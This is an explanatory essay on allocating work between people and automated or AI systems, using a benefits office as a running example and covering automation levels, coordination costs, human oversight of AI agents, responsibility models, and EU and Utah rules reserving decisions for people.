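Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-offs with licensed nuclear crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

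Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the procedure system kept working throughout. The fault was a valve in the plant that didn't close, and a working procedure system may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, however automated the system is. They also criticised the measure of awareness because it asked operators how important various plant readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

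The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the two halves of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues also suspected that it had too few crews to detect a difference. But the crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect, because operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that researchers should stop studying constrained, artificial situations and study the problems that designers of real systems face.

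Wickens and colleagues are right that a test of failing automation needs automation that fails, but most experiments test a narrow range of failures, in which the automation stops working or misses something for no apparent reason. Real automation often works as designed on bad information, as when faulty sensor data triggered an automatic function on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. In the benefits office, the outdated payslips after a flood would be an example, and the lumberjack experiments provide little evidence about whether caseworkers would notice them.

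### Newer tests

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups it missed six of 30 conflicts, and the students had to catch those six themselves.

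Students with the higher automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many. Their workload was not significantly lower. A 12-second delay matters a great deal between aircraft but hardly at all in a benefits office, where it is more important that someone catches the mistake.

Another experiment in simulated air traffic control, with 192 participants, complicates the advice to prefer less automation. This time the automation failed only once. The share of participants who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when fully automatic resolution failed, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlights to show them where to look. People who had both kinds of automation did best when only the automatic resolution failed, because the highlighting still drew their attention to the conflict.

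The two experiments' results may differ because people learn to stay alert after six failures but not after one. Automating the early stages also carries risks. If the office's AI system flags suspicious entries in bank statements, caseworkers may stop reading the unflagged ones while still believing they made the decision themselves.

Generative AI creates a further problem for this evidence. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, observe that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit may get the rules, an analysis of their own case, a recommendation and a finished letter in one reply. Researchers established the classic effects with trained operators doing limited tasks, and Pak and colleagues say it is an open question whether those effects persist, grow or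 change among untrained people who use AI for anything. The trained operators were often students with an hour or two of practice, but even they knew what a correct answer looked like. Many chatbot users don't, so they may not notice when the automation fails.

### Automation and control as separate scales

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person's control shrinks as the machine's share grows. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment, and can retake the picture. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate scales, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. Some machines, such as airbags, have to score low on human control because they must act before anyone could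 approve the action.

In the benefits office, the AI system could process routine claims from start to finish. Caseworkers would set the period for counting income and the kinds of claim the system may grant, and they could stop it or reverse any decision. If the system reports what it has done, Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put it at level 7. The scale would give the same level to a system that reports what it has done but that caseworkers can neither adjust nor stop.

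Shneiderman shows that high automation and high control are compatible, but people need time and knowledge to use that control. Caseworkers who may reverse any of 800 decisions a day but have time to read only 20 have much less control than the design suggests. Designers still have to find out whether people use the control they have been given.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, draw a similar distinction for research teams between who performs an activity and who has the authority to make the important decisions about it. They add that whoever chooses which evidence or options to present can shape a decision without having the authority to make it. The computer therefore has more influence at level 3 than it first seems to. If it narrows ten options down to three and drops the best one, the person still chooses among the three but can't pick the best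 option.

### Levels for AI agents

Levels of automation have returned in proposals for AI agents. In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the role left to the user:

| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps when asked |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and do the work together |
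| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | The agent works alone, except when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it and shut it down |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a poor one can be allowed to run unattended. The roles are easier to apply than the ten levels because users can usually tell which role they have.

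A single role rarely describes a whole job, though. Zheng and colleagues cite AutoResearchClaw, a system whose AI agents work through a research project on their own until they reach set checkpoints, where a person decides whether the work continues. The researcher is an approver at the checkpoints and an observer in between. Combining the roles with the four stages would make the split clearer. In the benefits office, a caseworker might be an observer while the agent collects documents, a consultant on how to count income, and the operator when the decision is a refusal.

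*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, suggests that people change roles as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

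Experienced users approve fewer steps and interrupt more often, perhaps because they have stopped checking every action and started watching for signs of trouble. That explanation would fit Shneiderman's view that people can hand over more work and still keep control, whereas on a single scale the two changes seem contradictory. But people who dislike the agent probably stop using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

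Programmers can run tests on the agent's work and undo most mistakes. A caseworker has no test to show that a refusal is wrong, and may learn of the mistake only when the applicant appeals. The benefits office should therefore be slower to move its caseworkers from approving to observing, even if programmers have made that change without much trouble.

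## Planning the coordination that the split creates

A caseworker who approves the AI system's decisions is doing coordination work that didn't exist when caseworkers decided every claim themselves. Caseworkers and the system also have to check each other's results, hand over files, report changes, watch for problems and wait for each other to finish. Applicants don't ask for any of this work, so a manager can easily leave it out of the plan, and staff then have to take time from other tasks to do it.

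### What the checking costs

Suppose a caseworker takes 12 minutes to decide an application and 3 minutes to check a decision by the AI system. The caseworkers decide the 200 unusual applications, and the system decides the 800 routine ones.

| Arrangement | Deciding | Checking | Caseworkers' hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 200 hours | none | 200 |
| Split by type, no checks | 40 hours | none | 40 |
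| Split by type, every routine decision checked | 40 hours | 40 hours | 80 |

The split with checks still saves 120 hours a day, but checking takes up half of the caseworkers' remaining time. The system makes 48 errors a day on routine files, so caseworkers spend at least 50 minutes checking for each error they catch, and 100 minutes if they catch only half of the errors.

The checks may still be worth the cost. If 12 minutes of a caseworker's time costs €20, as before, a check costs €5 and all 800 cost €4,000 a day. At €600 per wrong decision, the checks save more than they cost if they remove at least seven errors a day.

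But caseworkers can overturn decisions that were right. Suppose they catch 24 of the 48 errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the 752 correct decisions, or about eight. The checks then remove a net 16 errors. If they wrongly reverse 3%, the benefit almost disappears. This is a danger on routine files, where the system is more accurate than the people checking it. *Human Tool* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that collaboration could make results worse when the AI outperformed people working alone.

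The office could check only the files that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose it marks 200 routine files, and these contain 36 of the 48 errors. Checking them takes ten hours, or about 17 minutes per error. The other 12 errors cost €7,200, while checking the remaining 600 files would cost only €3,000. The office should therefore check those files too if its staff would remove at least five of the 12 errors.

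People may not notice that their checks are failing. *TeamBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for teams with separate roles, including a verifier who checks the work. In a small human study, members of all-human teams rated the verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5. They rarely named missed verification as the main reason for a failure, and more often blamed time pressure and missing information. Yet verifiers often approved work that failed the benchmark's grading. The office shouldn't rely on its caseworkers' impression that the checks are going well.

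Adding agents can also add coordination without adding output. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested teams of up to eight AI agents on programming tasks. In one experiment's eight-agent runs, four agents had no part of the work to do. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. They averaged 13.7 messages each per run, compared with 8.4 for each agent that had a part. Because the extra agents had nothing to contribute, the result can't show how coordination normally grows with team size, but it is a good reason to decide what a second caseworker or another sub-agent will do before adding them to a file.

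*Human Tool* proposes moving much of the coordination to the AI and calling on people only where their expertise is most needed. In many current designs, people decide when to involve the AI and how to use its output. In the benefits office, the system could reasonably follow up on missing documents and track who has each file. Letting it decide which files need a person is riskier, because its guesses can make an unusual file look routine.

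### Five requirements for a workable split

Feigh and Pritchett's *Requirements for effective function allocation* sets out conditions that any allocation should meet, whichever method produced it. The most basic is that each agent must be able to perform each function it receives, considering that function alone. A manager would violate this by having a caseworker watch the AI system's decisions all day and step in when one looks wrong, because people are bad at long periods of passive watching.

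Each agent must also be able to perform all its functions together. Suppose the ten caseworkers who share the routine files also have to decide the unusual ones. They then have 80 hours of work a day and only 70 hours to do it. If they do the unusual files first, they have 30 hours left, which is enough to check 600 routine decisions. The other 200 go out unchecked or wait.

A daily workload total can hide short periods of overload. An airliner's automatic flight system reduces the pilots' average workload, but when a controller changes the route, the pilots can suddenly have a lot of programming to do while answering the controller and finding new charts.

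Third, the split must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork. For example, if the AI system reads an applicant's bank statements while a caseworker reads the same applicant's payslips, each can do their part, but they must confer about every discrepancy. The system might also send its questions while the caseworker is on the phone to a frightened applicant, whereas a colleague at the next desk would hear the call and wait.

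Feigh and Pritchett don't define "reasonable", and what is reasonable depends on how long the work would take without the split. Spending 40 hours checking 800 files makes sense when deciding a file takes 12 minutes. If it took 4 minutes, the caseworkers could decide all 1,000 files in about 67 hours. The split, including checks, would take about 53 hours, so the office would be buying and maintaining an AI system to save about 13 hours a day.

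An allocation must also suit the way the work changes over time. When a pilot flies by hand with the automatic throttle on, the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch and the machine controls its speed. Each affects the other, even if a chart shows them as separate functions, so the pilot must correct the pitch when the speed changes. In the office, a new payslip might arrive after the AI system has calculated the income and before the caseworker decides. Unless something triggers a new calculation, the caseworker will use the old figure. Designers often discover such problems only in simulation or real operation. *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) develops measures for both settings, including measures of workload and interruptions.

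Finally, the allocation should be a deliberate decision, preferably an early one. Suppose the office buys software that shows caseworkers a recommendation but not the monthly income behind it. By the time the manager discovers that caseworkers need those figures, changing the software is too expensive, so the manager trains them to open the statements in another program. This adds a coordination task to every doubtful file because of a screen the office didn't design.

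These requirements are useful for rejecting a plan, but several plans may meet all five. Feigh and Pritchett don't offer a method for choosing between them.

### Is "who does what" the wrong question?

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) take the more radical view that planning coordination after allocating functions starts from the wrong place. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) They argue that methods that treat a machine as a substitute for a person cannot bring progress on coordination, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation changes how people work and requires them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

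Suppose a caseworker used to calculate applicants' income from their bank statements. While doing so, the caseworker sometimes noticed that rent payments had stopped, and phoned to ask whether the applicant had lost their home. An AI system now does the calculation just as accurately, but nobody looks for missing rent payments any more, because noticing them was never on the list of functions to be allocated.

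In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, Dekker and Woods also reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". If Dekker and Woods are right, the office has another reason to doubt that caseworkers will stay at 88% on unusual files, because after the split they will spend half their time checking a machine.

Lintern (2012) accepts in *Work-focused analysis and design* that critics of function allocation have identified real problems, but considers their proposed solutions counterproductive. Lintern argues that these solutions, if widely adopted, could cripple cognitive engineering, the discipline that designs systems around the thinking people do at work. The main reason Lintern gives is that cognitive engineering is a discipline of analysis and design, centred on people and their work. A designer has to produce something that others can build. For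 example, the engineer who writes the income calculator needs to know whether it will choose the period or only add up the payments.

Lintern seems right that designers can't drop the question of who does what. It makes little sense to ask how a caseworker and an AI system will work together on an income figure until somebody has at least a provisional idea of what each will do with it. Because of the criticism, though, the office has to treat its measurements as forecasts about jobs that the split will alter, and it should watch caseworkers at work before the change to find out what they do beyond the listed functions.

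Some later work on function allocation takes a similar middle position. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) argues that designers should consider ethics and cooperation as well as "who does what", but it still proposes a way to allocate functions.

### How closely the agents need to work together

Some functions need much more coordination than others. Huang and colleagues, in their study of lunar sampling, describe three levels of collaboration:

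- Labour division, in which a person or a machine can do the work alone and does so.
- Mutual assistance, in which one agent could do it alone but does it better with the other's help.
- Joint performance, in which neither can do it alone.

In the plan by Huang and colleagues, astronauts alone choose where to take samples. The system normally controls the rover, but if the control system fails, a person drives with whatever help the system can still give. People and the system watch for danger together during the drive, because the system can collect and combine far more data while people are better able to judge what it means. The researchers acknowledge that the plan is partly imaginary because they had little real data on such missions.

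In the benefits office, sending a payment is labour division, and working out a gardener's income is mutual assistance. Interviewing an applicant whose language no caseworker speaks could be joint performance, with the AI system translating and the caseworker deciding what to ask. Both then have to be available at the same time, and the caseworker needs some way to notice a bad translation.

Huang and colleagues leave open how people and machines should cooperate. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) provides a method for working this out. It cites March and Simon's observation that treating work purely as an assignment problem makes the problems of coordination disappear. In practice they remain, because what one agent does still depends on what the others do.

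Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, which must be met for the work to happen, from soft ones, which are optional but can improve the work. A colleague who says "I'm running late" meets a soft dependency. They also point out that meeting one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

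Their main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer fills it in as follows:

1. Break the work into tasks, and list the knowledge, skills and other capacities that each one requires.
2. List the possible team arrangements, each with one agent performing the task and others supporting it.
3. Rate each agent's ability to perform or support, using four colours.
4. Use the colours to find places where help is necessary or useful, and decide which of these to support.
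5. For each one, specify what the agents must be able to observe about each other, predict about each other, and direct each other to do.

The colours have different meanings for the two roles.

| Colour | Agent performing the task | Agent supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
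| Orange | Can contribute, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one. The method rates the robot yellow as performer and a person who can look at the obstacle yellow as supporter. The person must be able to see the obstacle (observe), the robot must reliably ask before it proceeds (predict), and the person's answer must change what the robot does (direct). In the original system, the robot sent a picture to a handheld computer and the person answered yes or no.

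The gardener's income would produce a similar row, shown here from top to bottom.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Calculate the applicant's monthly income |
| Required capacity | Choosing the period over which to count income |
| Performer | AI system: yellow, because it chooses well for steady wages but unreliably for seasonal work |
| Supporter | Caseworker: yellow, because the caseworker knows the rules on seasonal income |
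| Observe | The caseworker can see the income for each month and the period used. The system has the caseworker's notes from the phone call. |
| Predict | The caseworker can count on the system to stop and ask whenever two possible periods put the applicant on different sides of the limit |
| Direct | The caseworker can choose the period, and the system recalculates |

The gardener's last month and yearly average fall on different sides of the limit, so the system has to refer the choice between them to a caseworker. If 30 files a day raise this question and each answer takes two minutes, caseworkers will spend an hour a day on them. That is very little next to 40 hours of checking, and it is spent where the choice affects the claim. These referrals won't catch a bank statement that the system has misread, so they can replace only some of the checks.

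The designer should also fill in the opposite arrangement, in which the caseworker chooses the period and the system adds up the payments. The system would then be marked green as supporter, because it makes the work faster. The office could support both arrangements and use the second for every self-employed applicant.

### How coactive design did in a competition

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Johnson's team came first out of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points, and the second-placed team scored 39.

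The team first tried to automate part of the hose task by recording a successful sequence for grasping and lifting the hose, then having the robot replay it. The sequence often failed because the robot couldn't tell whether it had grasped the hose, as the table had already shown, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview each step, and eventually change, repeat or skip steps. In the five competition runs of the hose task, eight of the 50 recorded sequences still failed, but the team recovered every time.

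The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% required controlling individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. Removing the joint controls because operators hardly used them would have been a serious mistake, and the benefits office could make the same mistake by removing a caseworker's rarely used option to calculate income by hand.

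One victory is weak evidence for the method, though. The people who developed it were on the winning team, and they may have been better engineers than their rivals. They accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same tools without the method. The operator also had only one robot to look after, and on average paused the sequences nine times and corrected them seven times in a run of at most 30 minutes. A caseworker with 80 files a day can't give each one that much attention, so the office would have to be far more selective about where it plans for caseworkers to help.

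### Teams of people, and understanding that goes out of date

Coordination also depends on how people behave in groups. In *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, Joe and colleagues discuss five influences on a team: whether its members believe in working together, trust, communication, leadership, and monitoring with feedback. Most allocation methods assume good teamwork, and testing may not reveal the mistake because the testers aren't looking at social factors.

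One example is social loafing, in which people put less effort into group work when nobody can see their individual contribution. If all ten caseworkers check decisions from a common queue and the office counts only the total, each may check less carefully. Assigning each caseworker specific files and later telling them which errors they missed would probably help.

Joe and colleagues also argue that automation has no sense of responsibility, is indifferent to leadership, and communicates clumsily with people. The last point is weaker now than it was in 2015, because AI systems can hold a fluent conversation, but fluency can hide a misunderstanding. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models did less than people to establish that both sides understood each other. People ask for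 clarification or confirm what they have heard, whereas the models tended to assume that mutual understanding already existed.

Giving everyone the same documents doesn't solve this. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that goals and plans can stay in a shared file after their significance has changed. They describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it. Suppose the benefits office has written instructions for the AI system to count income over the last three months. An appeal court then rules that seasonal workers' income must be counted over a full year. The caseworkers discuss the ruling at a meeting, but nobody updates the instructions. The caseworkers and the system now apply different rules to seasonal workers, although they all have access to the same instructions.

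The office could list the events that should prompt a review of the instructions, such as a court ruling, a change in the law or a new version of the system, and name the person who must do the review. This adds coordination work, but only a few times a year rather than 800 times a day. Lindley and colleagues drew their framework from two team studies and their own experience with AI agents, and they have not yet tested whether following it improves a team's results. They also cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that giving AI agents files with background on a project raised running costs without generally improving success, so writing more instructions is unlikely to be enough.

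Evidence from one kind of human-AI team may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types, which differ in features such as how much members depend on each other, who leads and how long the team lasts. The teams in studies of "human-AI teams" include a person and an AI system deciding whom to let into a building, and two people working with an AI on an aerial photography mission. A manager who wants evidence that applies to the benefits office should look for studies of teams in which one member waits for another's output and the same people work together for months. An afternoon's experiment can show whether caseworkers understand the system's questions, but not whether they still read them carefully after six months.

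## Fixing authority and responsibility

The manager of the benefits office can't decide the whole division of work between caseworkers and the AI system alone. Under the statute, only a person may refuse an application, and the company that built the system has already decided which of the system's actions a caseworker can stop. Several parties therefore have to decide what each agent may do, and who is responsible for the result, before the first application arrives.

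### Who decides before the work starts

Lawmakers have the most power. They can reserve a function for people, forbid it, or let a machine perform it under certain conditions. Regulators apply the law by licensing people and products, demanding evidence and carrying out inspections. Some can also relax it. In Utah, a state AI office can agree to set a rule aside for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the legislature, or the agency through its normal rulemaking, can change the rule itself.

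An employer can be stricter than the law but not laxer. For example, the benefits office could have caseworkers decide every grant as well as every refusal. The office also sets how many minutes a caseworker gets for each file.

Designers have little formal power but a lot of practical influence, because a caseworker can't use an override that nobody built. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements and distinguishes the overrides and limits built into a design from the authority that the team allocates while it works. Even if the machine decides how to divide the work, as in a case that Mandischer and colleagues describe, somebody must first have allowed it to.

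These powers can work against each other. Suppose the law requires a person to decide refusals, but the office allows three minutes for each and the software opens every file with "refuse" already selected. The caseworker then decides very little, even though everyone has complied with the law.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, offer a rule that helps to detect such arrangements. An agent's ability should be no smaller than its authority, and its authority no smaller than its responsibility:

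ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so the rule works best as a checklist. An agent should answer only for things it may decide, and should be allowed to decide only things it can do well enough. It can have more ability than authority, so an AI system that could accurately decide which claims to refuse doesn't break the rule if the law lets only people refuse them.

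*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can complete whole trips by itself. The driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert and take over when the car sounds an alarm. The car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. If the alarm sounds two seconds before a collision and the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, the driver is held responsible for a crash they had the authority but not the ability to prevent.

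In an office, authority is more likely to be missing. A caseworker might sign refusals but need a supervisor's consent to reverse one. The office can fix this by letting the caseworker reverse refusals or by making the supervisor responsible for them.

The other kind of violation is a machine with permission to do something it does badly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' second scenario is a program that scores job candidates' video interviews. It infers traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and automatically rejects anyone who scores below the employer's threshold. The program learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews, so at best it recognises people who resemble the firm's well-rated staff, but the employer wants a more diverse workforce. Until somebody shows that the program can judge candidates,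 it should have less authority, perhaps only to schedule the interviews. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it let its AI system decide the unusual cases, because the system gets 30% of them wrong.

Checking each agent separately can still miss decisions that nobody answers for. A machine can't be answerable for anything, so its responsibility is zero and never exceeds its authority. If no caseworker answers for the machine's decisions either, every agent passes the check, but an applicant who loses their rent money has nobody to question. So the office also has to check that some person or organisation answers for each decision.

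### From meaningful human control to design requirements

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons and addresses this gap in responsibility. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons. A benefits system that refused more claims whenever the queue grew would fail this condition, because the length of the queue does not affect what an applicant is owed.

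The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. The office would fail this condition if the engineers knew only the software and the caseworkers knew only benefits law.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these conditions into four properties that a designer can work towards. The examples in the table apply them to the benefits office.

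| Property | What it could require in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on where it operates, as well as technical ones | The AI system decides only claims with steady wages, and never guesses from bank statements who drinks |
| People and machines have compatible pictures of the situation | Caseworkers can see which period the system used to count income, and know that it tends to fill gaps with guesses |
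| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority | Whoever signs a refusal has time to read the file and can reverse the decision |
| Each machine action links to a person who knows they answer for it | The record names the person who approved the rule for counting income, and that person has accepted the role |

The third property is close to Flemisch and colleagues' rule, and the fourth covers the case in which nobody is answerable. The researchers brainstormed the list across several disciplines and illustrated it with the car and hiring scenarios, but they did not test whether people have better control of systems built this way. Some of the properties are also hard to check, because nobody has said how compatible two pictures of a situation have to be.

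### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to quantify human involvement. They separate role responsibility, the duties a person answers for, from causal responsibility, how much the person actually contributes to what happens. Their model measures causal responsibility by calculating how uncertain someone who already knew everything the machine had worked out would still be about the final outcome.

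When the machine only makes a recommendation, *Y*, and the person makes the final decision, *Z*, the formula is:

person's causal share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains for someone who knows the recommendation.

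Suppose the AI system recommends granting half of a batch of claims and refusing the other half, and a caseworker makes the final decision on each. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendations has even odds of guessing each decision correctly, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the caseworker reverses 2% of the recommendations to grant and 2% of those to refuse, someone who has seen the recommendations can guess correctly 98% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02), or about 0.14 bits, so the caseworker's share is 14%.

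| Recommendations the caseworker reverses | Remaining uncertainty | Caseworker's causal share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

In the first row the caseworker is formally in charge of every claim and contributes nothing. This could happen even to a diligent caseworker with enough time, because someone who knows that the machine is much better will sensibly defer to it. Douer and Meyer modelled the operator of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator always had the final say, had some independent evidence and weighed it rationally against the machine's classification. The operator's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good.

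Whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only abort it made no difference in the model. But the model does not include time pressure, so it does not cover the files that a caseworker never reaches, where the difference matters a great deal.

People contribute more when they have information the machine lacks, such as what an applicant said on the phone, or when they disagree with the machine's designers about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as good as the operator, a very large disagreement raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

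The share doesn't measure how careful the person is, though. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every claim would score 100%, while one who studied every file and always agreed with the machine would score zero, the same as one who signed without reading. A low share should therefore prompt the office to find out what its caseworkers are doing, but it doesn't prove they are doing nothing. The weapon results were also calculated for an ideally rational operator, and real operators may rely on a machine much more or less than they should.

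Even so, an employer should hesitate to blame someone whose share of the responsibility is close to zero. Douer and Meyer warn that people kept in the loop can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when the system fails.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

One of the European Union's two main rules on this is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A national legislature could therefore let a benefits office automate refusals, so the EU's protection is weaker than the office's own statute, which reserves refusals for people outright.

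Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless it is reviewed by someone with the authority and competence to change it, so a routine signature isn't enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, an AI system that only recommends refusals could be treated as making the decision.

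The second rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. It requires designers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to make each decision.

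In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to both laws. The package included postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest in areas such as benefits. The EU adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

The GDPR part is still a proposal. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, but member states' first compromise draft apparently dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules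 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until Parliament and the member states agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

In the United States, many of the rules that reserve decisions for people come from professional licensing, which is mainly up to the states. Utah normally allows only doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners to prescribe drugs. About 40 states have passed laws on how far healthcare providers may use AI in clinical care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

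### Should the law reserve them?

One argument for reserving decisions for people is accountability. An employer can discipline a caseworker, which gives the caseworker a reason to be careful. But an organisation can also answer for its machine's mistakes by paying compensation, and it usually has more power to prevent them than the caseworker does.

The argument from legitimacy is that the power to take away someone's income should rest with officials who hold it by law and can recognise when a rule produces an absurd result. It is more convincing for a benefit refusal than for an acne cream, which no one has to use.

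Reserving a decision for a person may also make it easier to contest, because the applicant can explain circumstances that the form had no box for. A right of appeal to a person would achieve some of this while leaving the first decision to the machine, but many people don't appeal. If the system wrongly refused ten people a day and four appealed, the other six would lose their money even if caseworkers corrected all four mistakes.

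The main argument against reservation is that it can make outcomes worse, as it would for the office's routine claims. It can also leave people waiting for help. In a commentary described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the law professor Michelle Mello writes that AI prescription renewals could ease obstacles such as doctor shortages and high costs.

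The other objection is that the person's role can become nominal. In the pilot Mello discusses, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, as saying that doctors were in the loop in the pilot's first phase but "the AI is still doing all the work". If he is right, the doctors may still catch a rare dangerous error, but requiring their approval doesn't mean that they are making the decisions.

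Reservation makes most sense where a person has something to add and enough time to add it. That is true of the office's unusual claims, where caseworkers are much more accurate, but not of routine grants. Routine refusals are harder to settle, because the machine is more accurate but a mistake can make somebody lose their home. The office could require a caseworker to telephone the applicant before refusing. The caseworker would then have information that the machine doesn't, so the person required by law would contribute to the decision as well as sign it.

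### Utah's acne prescriptions

A lawmaker who can't tell whether a machine is good enough could also let the machine's authority grow as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose app began prescribing for acne on 5 October 2026. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, considers their medical history and picks one of eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, under 18 or has severe acne.

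The state has waived, for this service only, its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe. The waiver lasts one year and may be extended. The patient numbers in the table come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), and the details of the reviews come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Patients | Who releases the prescription | What physicians review |
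|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Physicians | Every prescription, beforehand, by two physicians |
| Next 400 | The app | Every prescription, afterwards, once a week |
| All later patients | The app | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month, plus any case with a reported harm or disagreement |

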